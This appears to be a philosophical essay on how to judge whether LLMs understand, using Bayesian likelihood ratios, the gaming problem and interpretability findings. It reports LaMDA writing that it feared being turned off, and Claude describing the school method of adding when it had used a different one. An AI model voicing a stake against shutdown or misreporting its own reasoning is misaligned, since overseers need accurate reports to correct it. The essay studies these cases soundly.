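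Later studies have found similar gaps in other subjects, though not everywhere. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows with how well they use this to predict or judge what she does. On one benchmark, a Llama model got 99.4% on the first kind of question and 27.5% on the second, and the gap for other models was at least 21 points. On another benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying the knowledge than at stating it. How well a model's correct statements predict its ability to apply the knowledge therefore depends on the task.

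*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on definitions. Every model in the study accepted the same 69 falsified definitions of technical terms. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one simpler model rejected. One definition of a standby system left out the words "in a primary element", and a reasoning model seems to have supplied the missing idea from its own knowledge. A charitable human expert might do the same, so the mistake may reflect too much background knowledge rather than too little.

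A model that can define a concept but fails to use it correctly may still have some understanding of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for such a gap: the ability is missing, the model has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or the relevant representations exist but don't guide what the model does. Prompts that walk a model through the steps often help, which supports the second explanation. Keller and Eisenmann likewise warn against treating failures on particular tasks as proof that a capacity is wholly absent. The Potemkin results support the narrower conclusion that a correct definition was not sufficient for understanding in these seven models.

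### A test for one population may fail for another

When a child multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly on paper, her teacher can conclude that she understands long multiplication. Nobody concludes this about a pocket calculator that gets the same answer. The problem is a good test for children because a child who doesn't understand the method almost never gets the answer right.

Many exams rely on the fact that people have limited memories and little time to revise. Students can't memorise the answers to everything an examiner might ask, and it is usually easier for them to learn the principle. An LLM may have read thousands of definitions of "Nash equilibrium" and thousands of worked answers to past papers. A good answer from an LLM can still be evidence of understanding, but it is weaker evidence than the same answer from a student.

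Anyone using a human exam on LLMs therefore has to show that LLMs without understanding would also fail it. One way is to add new questions that apply the concept in unfamiliar settings and see whether success on the exam predicts success on them. The examiner has to repeat this check for new kinds of model, since o3-mini almost never contradicted itself where GPT-4o often did. The questions about ethanol and frozen ponds are a small version of this check for the chatbot that explained why ice floats.

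## Judging each case by the weight of evidence

A correct answer about ice in ethanol should make us more confident that a chatbot understands why ice floats. How much more depends on how easily a chatbot that didn't understand could have given the same answer. Someone who uses the evidence-based method judges this for each observation and combines the results.

### What counts as a case

Each verdict covers one case, usually a particular system's understanding of a particular subject. If the chatbot answers questions about ice well, that is some evidence that it understands why ships float, but very little evidence that it understands inheritance tax. Sometimes the case is a single answer, because a user about to act on a reply wants to know whether the chatbot understood that question, which it may have misread even if it generally understands the subject.

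Researchers already judge animal sentience, the capacity to feel, in this way. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the approach in an Aeon essay that York University's YFile (2023) also carried. No single test settles whether a crab feels pain, so researchers look for several markers. They check whether it nurses an injury until it heals, whether it gives up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe enough, and whether it learns to avoid the place where it was hurt and to prefer a place where it could get a painkiller. Andrews and Birch compare this to diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Such evidence has changed people's minds about invertebrates, and UK law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient.

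This method uses indicators in place of markers. An indicator is a feature that makes understanding more or less likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A right answer to an unfamiliar question about ice is an indicator, and so is a contradiction two messages later. A teacher using this method gathers such observations, asks how likely each would be with and without understanding, looks for facts that would undermine the evidence, and revises her estimate of how likely understanding is. She can repeat this whenever she learns something new.

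### How much an observation is worth

Let U stand for "the system understands" and E for an observation. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, gives the size of the revision:

P(U | E) / P(¬U | E) = P(U) / P(¬U) × P(E | U) / P(E | ¬U)

The left-hand side is the odds of understanding after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system understands divided by its probability if the system doesn't. A ratio above 1 supports understanding, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

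Suppose the teacher starts with a credence of 0.2 that the chatbot understands why ice floats, which is odds of 1 to 4. She asks three new questions and gets three right answers. She estimates that a chatbot that understood would get each one right 90% of the time, and that a chatbot that didn't would manage 30%, so each right answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the answers are independent, she multiplies the ratios:

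1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

Odds of 6.75 to 1 are a credence of 6.75/7.75, or about 0.87.

But all three right answers may have the same cause, such as a page in the training text that discusses all three questions. In that case, once she has seen the first right answer, she should expect the other two whether or not the chatbot understands. She should therefore count the ratio of 3 only once, which gives odds of 0.75 to 1 and a credence of about 0.43.

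She probably won't know whether such a page exists. Suppose that, if the chatbot doesn't understand, it has a 20% chance of having memorised a page with all the answers, and otherwise gets each question right only 12.5% of the time. Its overall success rate on each question is still 30%. But the probability of three right answers without understanding is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.20, while the probability with understanding is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The three answers have a ratio of only about 3.6, and her credence rises to 0.47. A one-in-five chance of a shared source removes most of the value of the second and third answers. She would do better to ask three questions that are unlikely to have appeared on the same page.

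The same estimates determine how much a wrong answer lowers the teacher's credence that the chatbot understands. A chatbot that understands gets a question wrong 10% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it wrong 70% of the time, so a wrong answer divides the odds that it understands by seven. If her credence had reached 0.87 and the chatbot then got a fourth question wrong, it would fall to about 0.49.

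Nobody has measured how often a chatbot without understanding would answer such questions correctly, so these figures are guesses. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which guesses matter most, in this case the success rate without understanding and the chance of a shared source.

### Conditions as extreme likelihoods

The formula also covers the condition-based method. If N is necessary for understanding, the probability of finding N absent in something that understands is zero. So when the teacher finds that the chatbot lacks N, she multiplies her odds by zero, and no number of good answers can raise them again. If a condition is sufficient, nothing without understanding meets it, so once she is sure that the chatbot meets it, she should be certain that the chatbot understands.

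An indicator has a likelihood ratio between these extremes. Suppose she thinks that 5% of the things that understand something have no body, and that half the things that understand nothing have no body. Learning that the chatbot has no body then multiplies her odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and lowers her credence from 0.2 to about 0.02. If the chatbot also gives the three independent right answers, her odds are 1/4 × 0.1 × 27 = 0.675, a credence of about 0.40. The missing body is strong evidence against understanding, but the answers more than offset it. If she had put the first figure at zero instead of 5%, her credence would be zero regardless of the answers.

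### What can defeat the evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues propose that we treat something that seems to have a mind as having one unless we find a defeater, a fact that removes or outweighs our reason for thinking so. In one of their examples, a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor should suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers to questions the tutor had used before. The original results haven't changed, but the tutor now has reason to think that a student who didn't understand arithmetic could easily have produced them.

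New questions can expose the same defeater in LLMs, but it is hard to say how different a new question has to be. A model that has memorised a puzzle from the web may still solve it if the examiner changes only the characters' names. But if she requires completely unfamiliar problems, she sets a standard that people don't meet either, since they also do better on problems of a familiar form.

As a general defeater, sceptics also argue that an LLM only predicts the next token, so we don't need understanding to explain its answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the prediction explanation is better. Often they don't compete. One way for a model to predict what follows "2 + 2 =" is to add. Similarly, an account of a student's neurons doesn't show that she isn't adding.

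The prediction explanation also fits every answer, including the wrong ones. If we say that the chatbot understands density, we expect it to get the ethanol question right, but "it predicts the next token" gives us no idea what it will answer. A specific claim, such as that a web page contained the ethanol question and its answer, is a much better defeater because we can check it by asking something the page doesn't cover.

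### Cappelen and Dever's argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever think the evidence that LLMs have minds is already strong, and that anyone who has used ChatGPT has some of it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are excellent at detecting mental states and intentional actions, so the judgements they make by using this ability are strong evidence.
2. Many people have observed LLMs and judged in this way that LLMs say things, believe things and act intentionally.
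3. So there is a vast amount of strong evidence that LLMs do these things.
4. When there is a vast amount of strong evidence for a claim, and no countervailing evidence, we should believe it.
5. So, unless there is countervailing evidence, we should believe that LLMs say things, believe things and act intentionally.

To support the claim that we detect minds reliably, they ask how often you have talked to something, thought it had a mind, and then discovered that it didn't. This almost never happens, and when an automated telephone menu fools someone, she realizes her mistake after a short exchange. They add that we are worse at telling whether a bird is a robin than at telling whether it has a mind. If pressed, they would put our reliability well over 99%.

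Cappelen and Dever's evidence that people judge LLMs in this way comes from how people talk about them. A woman who says her refrigerator is angry with her will back down if someone asks whether refrigerators can get angry. But a woman who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London won't back down, and will say that it gave her detailed instructions with several options. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the claim about ChatGPT, unlike the one about the refrigerator, isn't loose talk.

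This test probably shows less than they want. A driver who says the satnav told her to turn left will also stand by that statement, but she doesn't think the satnav believes anything. We use words such as "told" and "answered" literally for many devices that deliver information. A better test would be whether people stand by "ChatGPT believes that the Piccadilly line is cheaper", and their answers may vary more.

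The number of people who make these judgements also adds less evidence than it seems to. Everyone who looks at a straight stick half under water sees it as bent, and a million observers are no better evidence that it is bent than ten. ChatGPT users all apply the same human ability to much the same product. If that ability fails on fluent text, it fails for all of them, so we should count their judgements more like the three answers from one web page than like three independent results.

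### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever then extend this verdict by using links between mental states. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that can choose actions that serve its goals and give answers that fit the questions can reason. If ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it, we can therefore infer that it has most of the other features of a mind.

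They imagine a man called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that teachers set exams because right answers show what students know. If Adam rejects that link, he will have trouble finding out what anyone knows, and if he rejects it only for chatbots, he needs to explain why.

Adam has a possible reason to discount the chatbot's correct answer, because a test that works for one population may not work for another. But he would still have to explain what about chatbots keeps a correct answer from indicating knowledge. Until he does, the answer seems to be at least some evidence of knowledge.

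Cappelen and Dever think it is reasonable to infer an intention when we see an action, even if something could perhaps act without intentions. They don't claim that the links hold by necessity. Because each link can fail, the inference gets weaker as the chain gets longer. Suppose the teacher is 87% confident that the chatbot answers her questions in the full sense, and thinks that each of the three links from answering to goals holds 95% of the time. The chain then supports only about 75% confidence (0.87 × 0.95³) that the chatbot has goals.

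She must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her only reason to think the chatbot has beliefs is that it answers questions, she can't then use its beliefs to confirm that it really answers them. Cappelen and Dever say that the evidence for the different parts of a mind is stronger together than separately, which is true when each part has some evidence of its own. For example, if a chatbot recommends the cheapest train and later books it without being reminded, the booking is additional evidence that it had a goal.

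### Evidence for a mind and what a mind is

Cappelen and Dever claim only that conversation with ChatGPT is strong evidence that it understands, so they can accept that Searle in his room and Block's machine don't understand, although both would converse perfectly well. Their argument can look like functionalism, the theory that to have a belief is to be in a state with a certain causal role, such as combining with desires to produce actions. But a functionalist who finds the right causal roles in a chatbot concludes that it has beliefs because, on her theory, having beliefs is nothing more than being in states with those roles.

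They compare this with finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He might be innocent, but we already knew that the evidence could mislead us, so being reminded of this shouldn't make us any less confident that he is the murderer. They argue that thought experiments likewise show only that a system could converse without understanding, which is no reason to think that ChatGPT does so.

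Cappelen and Dever are right about remote possibilities. The formula uses the probability of the evidence without understanding, and Block's machine adds practically nothing to that probability because nobody could build one. But suppose we learn that we have wandered onto a film set. People on film sets often stand over bodies with knives, so Jones now looks much less guilty. A sceptic can say that chatbots put us in a similar position, since developers train them to produce the kind of text that people with understanding write. This training is a fact about how the evidence came about, not a thought experiment. Cappelen and Dever accept that a sceptic can argue from a specific fact about LLMs, as long as he shows that it matters.

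### Detectors that learned on people

Our judgements about minds may be right more than 99% of the time, but nearly all of them concern people, animals, plants and household objects, which are easy to tell apart in several ways. Until recently, only people held fluent conversations, so someone who treated fluent conversation as proof of a mind would have been right every time. That record wouldn't tell us how well they would judge a fluent machine. English settlers in North America had a similar problem. A red breast had been a good sign of a robin at home, so they called a red-breasted thrush a robin.

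Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we detect people and only infer that they have minds. They doubt it, because readers of science fiction readily attribute minds to creatures with very strange bodies. The example shows that we don't rely on human shape, but we may still rely on conversation, since most of those creatures talk.

ELIZA is the case they find most worrying, because some people took it for a person. They cite the transcript of a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA. After four sentences from the program, he called the exchange ridiculous and asked to talk in person. They conclude that brief exposure can fool us but our considered judgements are reliable, and that people have now spent far longer with LLMs than anyone needed to see through ELIZA.

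Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet soon after she began using it, she asked him to leave the room. Decades later, ELIZA still fooled some participants in Jones and Bergen's experiments. We are now sure that ELIZA has no mind partly because we know how it works, not only because we have talked to it for long enough. If our considered judgement of ELIZA depended on that knowledge, our judgement of LLMs should also take into account how they work.

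### Clever Hans

Careful observers can also go wrong if they don't think of the right alternative explanation. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trickery, partly because he could answer strangers when his owner was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and he nearly always failed. Hans had been watching for slight movements that people unintentionally made when he reached the right number.

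The commission's evidence counted strongly against cheating by the owner, but not against involuntary signals from whoever asked the question. A horse that can read such signals will also do well with strangers, so his success with them didn't favour arithmetic over signals. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The teacher with the chatbot faces the same danger of overlooking an explanation when she estimates how often it would succeed without understanding. Her estimate should cover every way it could do so, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

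Cappelen and Dever accept that Hans couldn't do arithmetic but warn against drawing too general a lesson. They imagine a Clever Mathematician who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' faces. He starts to draw a line, sees their eyes light up, and continues it. The line helps his colleagues see the geometry better, which improves their reactions. He can also prove lemmas (smaller results) and use them to prove theorems, whereas Hans couldn't have shown that addition gives the same result in either order. Cappelen and Dever say that at some point this man is just a mathematician with an unusual method.

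Pfungst's test suggests that the audience is doing the mathematics if the Clever Mathematician can prove only what someone in it already knows how to prove, but that he is contributing something if he can prove theorems that none of them could prove alone. The same goes for a chatbot and the people who wrote its training text.

### The gaming problem

Andrews and Birch discuss a difficulty with chatbots that doesn't arise with horses or crabs. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, leaked conversations in which it wrote that it had a very deep fear of being turned off, which would be exactly like death. In a person, these words would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of feelings that people find believable, so we should expect it to write such sentences whether or not it feels anything.

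The gaming problem occurs when a system that isn't sentient uses human training data to mimic behaviour that persuades people it is sentient. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. The problem also extends beyond words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient to train doctors, and when someone presses on it, a program turns the pressure into a pained facial expression. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person but no evidence of pain in this robot.

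In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that when a mouse behaves as if it were in pain, we don't have to worry, as we do with a chatbot, that it knows what humans find persuasive and has decided to persuade us. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, he says that even if an AI system showed every marker of sentience, we would have to ask whether it did so because it was sentient or because it had learned how to persuade us. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the behavior is if the system is sentient with how probable it is if the system is not. If LaMDA would write about its fear of death just as often without sentience as with it, the ratio is 1, and its writing about that fear is not evidence for or against sentience.

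Lemoine's case also casts doubt on the claim that our considered judgements are reliable. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch points out that LaMDA convinced a highly skilled AI expert with text alone. Cappelen and Dever can reply that they take no position on consciousness, and that Lemoine may have been right that LaMDA understood him even if he was wrong that it was afraid. But they would have to explain why his judgement was reliable about understanding if it was mistaken about fear.

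The gaming problem affects some signs of understanding as badly as it affects signs of sentience. A chatbot can write "Ah, I see what you mean!" or explain fluently why ice floats because people have written such things many times. Success on unfamiliar problems is harder to fake. A chatbot can write "I am afraid" whether or not it feels fear, but it can't reliably solve new problems unless something in it leads to the right answers, though that something might be less than understanding.

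Grzankowski and colleagues similarly distinguish between LLMs' reports of experience and their reasoning. They think training on people's reports of experience plausibly explains in full how LLMs produce such reports, and so competes with the explanation that LLMs have experiences. They don't think training competes with reasoning as an explanation in the same way, because a model may have learned to reason while learning to predict text. Anyone who thinks understanding is itself partly an experience will reject this distinction and regard a model's right answers much as Andrews and Birch regard LaMDA's professed fear.

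One remedy is to test a system only on what it hasn't read about. Susan Schneider proposed a consciousness test that would be given only to AI systems with no access to information about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that this may be impossible for LLMs. A model would presumably need exposure to language about consciousness to understand the test, but that exposure might let it game the test.

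Understanding why ice floats is easier to test in this way, because an examiner can use familiar words to describe something new. If a liquid called glorp weighs 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre and shrinks by a tenth when it freezes, the examiner can ask whether frozen glorp would float in liquid glorp and whether it would float in water. It would sink in liquid glorp and float in water, because it weighs about 0.89 grams per cubic centimetre. The chatbot can't have read the answer, although it may have read about similar liquids. Andrews and Birch would rather rely on features that a system can't game, such as the kinds of computation it performs, which is one reason to look inside the model.

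### Evidence chosen to suit

People usually see a chatbot's answers because someone chose to share them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 20 questions about ice and posts the best three answers. A teacher who hasn't tested the chatbot sees the post. If she gave these answers the same weight as answers to three questions of her own, her credence that the chatbot understands ice would rise from 0.2 to 0.87. But a chatbot that gets each question right 30% of the time has a 96% chance of getting at least three right out of 20, and one that understands is almost certain to do so. The likelihood ratio of the post is therefore about 1.04, and her credence should rise only to about 0.21.

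Selection can also mislead in the other direction. A sceptic might ask a chatbot 20 questions and post one absurd mistake. A chatbot that understands and has a 90% chance of getting each question right still has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in 20, while one that doesn't understand is almost certain to make one. The post should therefore lower the teacher's credence that the chatbot understands only slightly, from 0.2 to about 0.18.

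Examiners can avoid selecting only the evidence that suits them by fixing the questions in advance and publishing every answer. It is harder to stop people from choosing likelihoods that support the view they already hold. A sceptic can decide after a good answer that any chatbot could have produced it, and an enthusiast can decide after a bad one that even someone who understood might have made the same mistake. It would help if both wrote down before the test how likely they thought a right answer was, with and without understanding.

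### Whether the method hides a definition

A defender of the condition-based method can object that these likelihoods already depend on a definition. When the teacher says that a right answer is three times as likely given understanding, she must have some idea of what understanding is. If she thought understanding included conscious experience, and that chatbots without it answer just as well, she would put the ratio near 1. On this view, she is using a definition she hasn't stated, so nobody can criticise it.

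Grzankowski and colleagues describe a version of this difficulty, which they call the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. This discomfort could be part of what it is to have a belief, or it could just happen to accompany beliefs in humans. If it is part of belief, anything that never feels this discomfort may have no beliefs. On a much looser account, even a chess computer has beliefs. The account we accept determines how much a difference between an LLM and a person counts against the LLM.

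Cappelen and Dever reply that people often recognise things they can't define. A biologist who wants to study frogs goes out and finds some. People could do this long before anyone knew about genes, and biologists still disagree about whether genes, ancestry or interbreeding makes an animal a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Nobody starts with a theory of linguistic competence, and linguists still can't state all the grammatical rules of any human language.

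These examples show that we don't need a definition in ordinary cases. Nora's case is ordinary because she is a human being, like every other speaker of Mandarin we have met, and everyone agrees that she understands the language if she can chat about anything that comes up. An LLM is more like a very lifelike mechanical frog. A biologist who found one would need some view about which features matter, since otherwise its jumping and croaking might convince him that it was a frog. But he wouldn't need a definition to see that the battery, and the fact that it had never been a tadpole, were strong evidence that it wasn't one.

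Judging case by case also risks building the verdict into the description of the evidence. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that someone trying to persuade sceptics about the Loch Ness monster should offer reports of sightings as evidence, not sightings. Yet their own starting point is that ChatGPT understands our questions, which sceptics deny. They answer that no starting point will convince everyone, but that most people without a theory accept theirs. That may be a good enough reason for them to believe their conclusion, but a sceptic will want the evidence in terms he also accepts, for example that ChatGPT replied "It would sink".

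Andrews and Birch answer a similar objection about animals, that we can't assess an octopus without first having a theory of sentience. They say the objection fails because an octopus isn't mimicking us, so when it shows a long and varied list of markers, the best explanation is that it is sentient, not that it knew what was on the list. This answers the worry about imitation well, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about definitions. Someone still has to decide which markers go on the list, which is the problem of the criterion again.

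The teacher can also answer the charge by using several accounts of understanding at once. Suppose she gives two accounts a credence of one half each. On the first, understanding is an ability to work out new cases, and her three independent results raise her credence that the chatbot understands from 0.2 to 0.87. On the second, understanding requires an experience that the answers give no evidence about, so her credence stays at 0.2. Her overall credence is then 0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.54.

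She reached a verdict without choosing a definition, but she still relied on views about what understanding might be, so the charge is partly right. Her views can be rough and she can change them, which is easier than defending a complete list of conditions, but they still affect the result a good deal. Someone sure of the first account would be at 0.87 and someone sure of the second would be at 0.2, even if they agreed that all three answers were correct, independent and honestly chosen.

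## Evidence from inside the model

The teacher who asked three questions about ice ended with a credence of only 0.47 that the chatbot understood, because it might have memorised a web page that answered all three. She could ask more questions, or she could find out how the chatbot produced its answers. Suppose researchers can trace the answers back through the network and report whether they came from such a page. They report "no page" 90% of the time when the chatbot didn't use one, but also 20% of the time when it did. Assuming that a chatbot that understands wouldn't need the page, a report of "no page" raises the teacher's credence to about 0.80, and a report of a page lowers it to about 0.10.

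Internal evidence helps the evidence-based method by helping to distinguish between rival explanations of the same behaviour. It helps the condition-based method more directly, because conversation alone can't show whether a system meets internal conditions, such as having a model of the subject.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the details of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They had it name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances. A doctor would say the same, because the details suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. But Claude could have picked the answer just because "visual disturbances" often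 appears alongside those symptoms in medical texts.

The researchers traced the answer and found that the patient's details had activated a representation of preeclampsia, which in turn activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the representation of preeclampsia, Claude's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders it had also represented as a possible diagnosis. This is good evidence that Claude's answer to this prompt depended on the diagnosis of preeclampsia, but weaker evidence about how it would handle other patients.

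Tracing can also provide evidence against understanding. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable, and it did so reliably. They looked inside the model and found that it was relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. When they swapped in an actor associated with the opposite kind of review, the model's judgement often flipped.

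### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Beckmann and Queloz sort such findings into three tiers. They start from the idea that understanding consists of seeing connections, and ask what kind of connection a model's internal organisation captures.

| Tier | What the model connects | Internal organisation |
|---|---|---|
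| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, which the model may update as the situation changes |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A circuit that carries out a general procedure |

The activations of a layer's artificial neurons form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space. If the point lies far along a certain direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving, say, fur. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, so a single neuron usually contributes to many features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the layer's activations using only a few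 active units at a time. They then look at which inputs activate each unit.

Using this method, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The first results show that the feature is active when the topic appears, and the intervention shows that it also affects what the model writes.

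The best-known finding for the second tier concerns the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the current position, because any disc may have flipped several times. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening they had removed from its training data. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

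Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict Othello moves kept track of the board. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues later showed that much simpler probes also work if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". They also noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its board near the end of a game, perhaps because easier rules of thumb were enough by then.

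Beckmann and Queloz apply the tiers to how a model handles a particular task, not to LLMs as a class. The same model may recite one answer from memory and work out another. Their classification depends on their starting idea, which most philosophical accounts of understanding share in some form. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can accept every finding in the table and still deny that any tier is understanding.

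### From memorising to a general rule

The main example of the third tier is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 13. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the network on some of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums, without giving it any rules, and tested it on the rest.

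The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the held-back ones, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the held-back sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking", and Alethea Power and colleagues had reported it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues then took the network apart and found that it was adding by rotation:

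1. It turns each number into an angle. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, or about 175°, and 71 becomes about 226°. It stores each angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two angles, *x* and *y*, using the school formulas cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The total is about 401°, which is the same position as 41°, so the network never has to subtract 113.
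3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The number 13 is at 41°, so the gap is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible.

A cosine hardly changes near its peak, so the wrong answer 14 still scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turned 40 times as fast, 14 would score only −0.61. There, 30 would score 0.99, but it scores just 0.59 on the slow circle. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

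Nanda and colleagues also tracked how this procedure developed. At different points in training, they disabled the rotation circuit to see how well the network did without it, and disabled everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the circuit while its test results were still poor, and finally discarded what it had memorised, which was when its test results suddenly improved. They had trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and they saw grokking only when they applied such pressure.

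The network gave the same answers to the training sums before and after this change, so no test limited to those sums could have detected it. Internal evidence is most useful in such cases. Here, testing the network on the held-back sums also revealed the change, but examiners of a large chatbot rarely know which questions it hasn't seen.

Under the condition-based method, the verdict on the finished network depends on which condition is used. If understanding a set of facts means having a short description that generates them, the network understands modular addition. It does badly on Hills's list of abilities, since it can't follow or give an explanation. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding that epistemologists discuss, because it relies on true geometric connections and extends to new cases. That seems too generous,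 since a pocket calculator's procedure is also general and relies on mathematical truths, and nobody thinks the calculator grasps them. The network did find its procedure for itself, whereas engineers built the calculator's, but that difference doesn't affect whether any of these conditions is met.

Under the evidence-based method, the internal and external evidence together almost rule out the view that the network only memorised sums modulo 113. They show very little about whether it understands arithmetic, since it can't give any answer above 112. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) repeated the experiment with a slightly different network, trained on 60% of the sums, and got the same late jump. He counts the result as an especially clear case of understanding, but adds that nothing suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

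### How Claude adds 36 and 59

LLMs learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and the result is less tidy. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses at least two pathways in parallel:

1. One pathway estimates the size of the answer and arrives at something near 92.
2. The other looks only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and works out that the answer ends in 5.

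Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. Neither pathway could have found the answer alone, but once the last digit is fixed, the estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without changing the result.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had used a different one.

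Someone who judges understanding by necessary and sufficient conditions has to decide what the conditions apply to. If understanding addition requires using a procedure that works for numbers of any length, these two pathways don't qualify, at least as far as the researchers traced them. If it requires the ability to explain addition, Claude's answer counts in its favour, because it explains addition correctly even though it misdescribes how Claude adds. If it requires acting on the principles one states, Claude fails on this occasion. Most accounts of understanding leave the choice among these requirements unspecified, because in people the three usually go together.

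A judge who uses the evidence-based method learns mainly how much weight to give Claude's explanations. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give credit for a stated procedure only if the system used it. Claude's description of carrying fails that test, so we can learn little from it about how Claude would do on, say, ten-digit sums. The correct answer is still evidence of something better than recall, because the pathways would work for many other pairs of numbers. A person who is quick at mental arithmetic might also estimate, check the last digit and then recite the school method when asked how she did it. We would want to see whether she could use the school method when the shortcut failed. An examiner can test Claude in a similar way by asking it to write out each step of a longer sum.

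According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found a more general adding mechanism in another LLM, the fairly small Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of addition. To find the month eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It uses the same set of circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, although the researchers had expected it to use a circle with 12 positions for months. So a model trained on general text can develop a procedure that it reuses across subjects, though this procedure too combines several partial calculations.

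### The polyphonic conception

Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of mixture, which they call polyphony, is normal in LLMs. They compare a model's layers to panels of jurors who work one after another. Each panel reads the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides and no juror sees the whole case, but at the end the jury has to give a single verdict, which corresponds to the next token.

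They find such mixtures at every scale. What researchers call the Texas feature is a family of similar features. Within a circuit, one part can often stand in for another. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and if researchers disable one of the components that copy her name, later components take over. Whole circuits can also be interchangeable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task by itself, penalising the reuse of connections each time. They kept finding new sets that overlapped very little.

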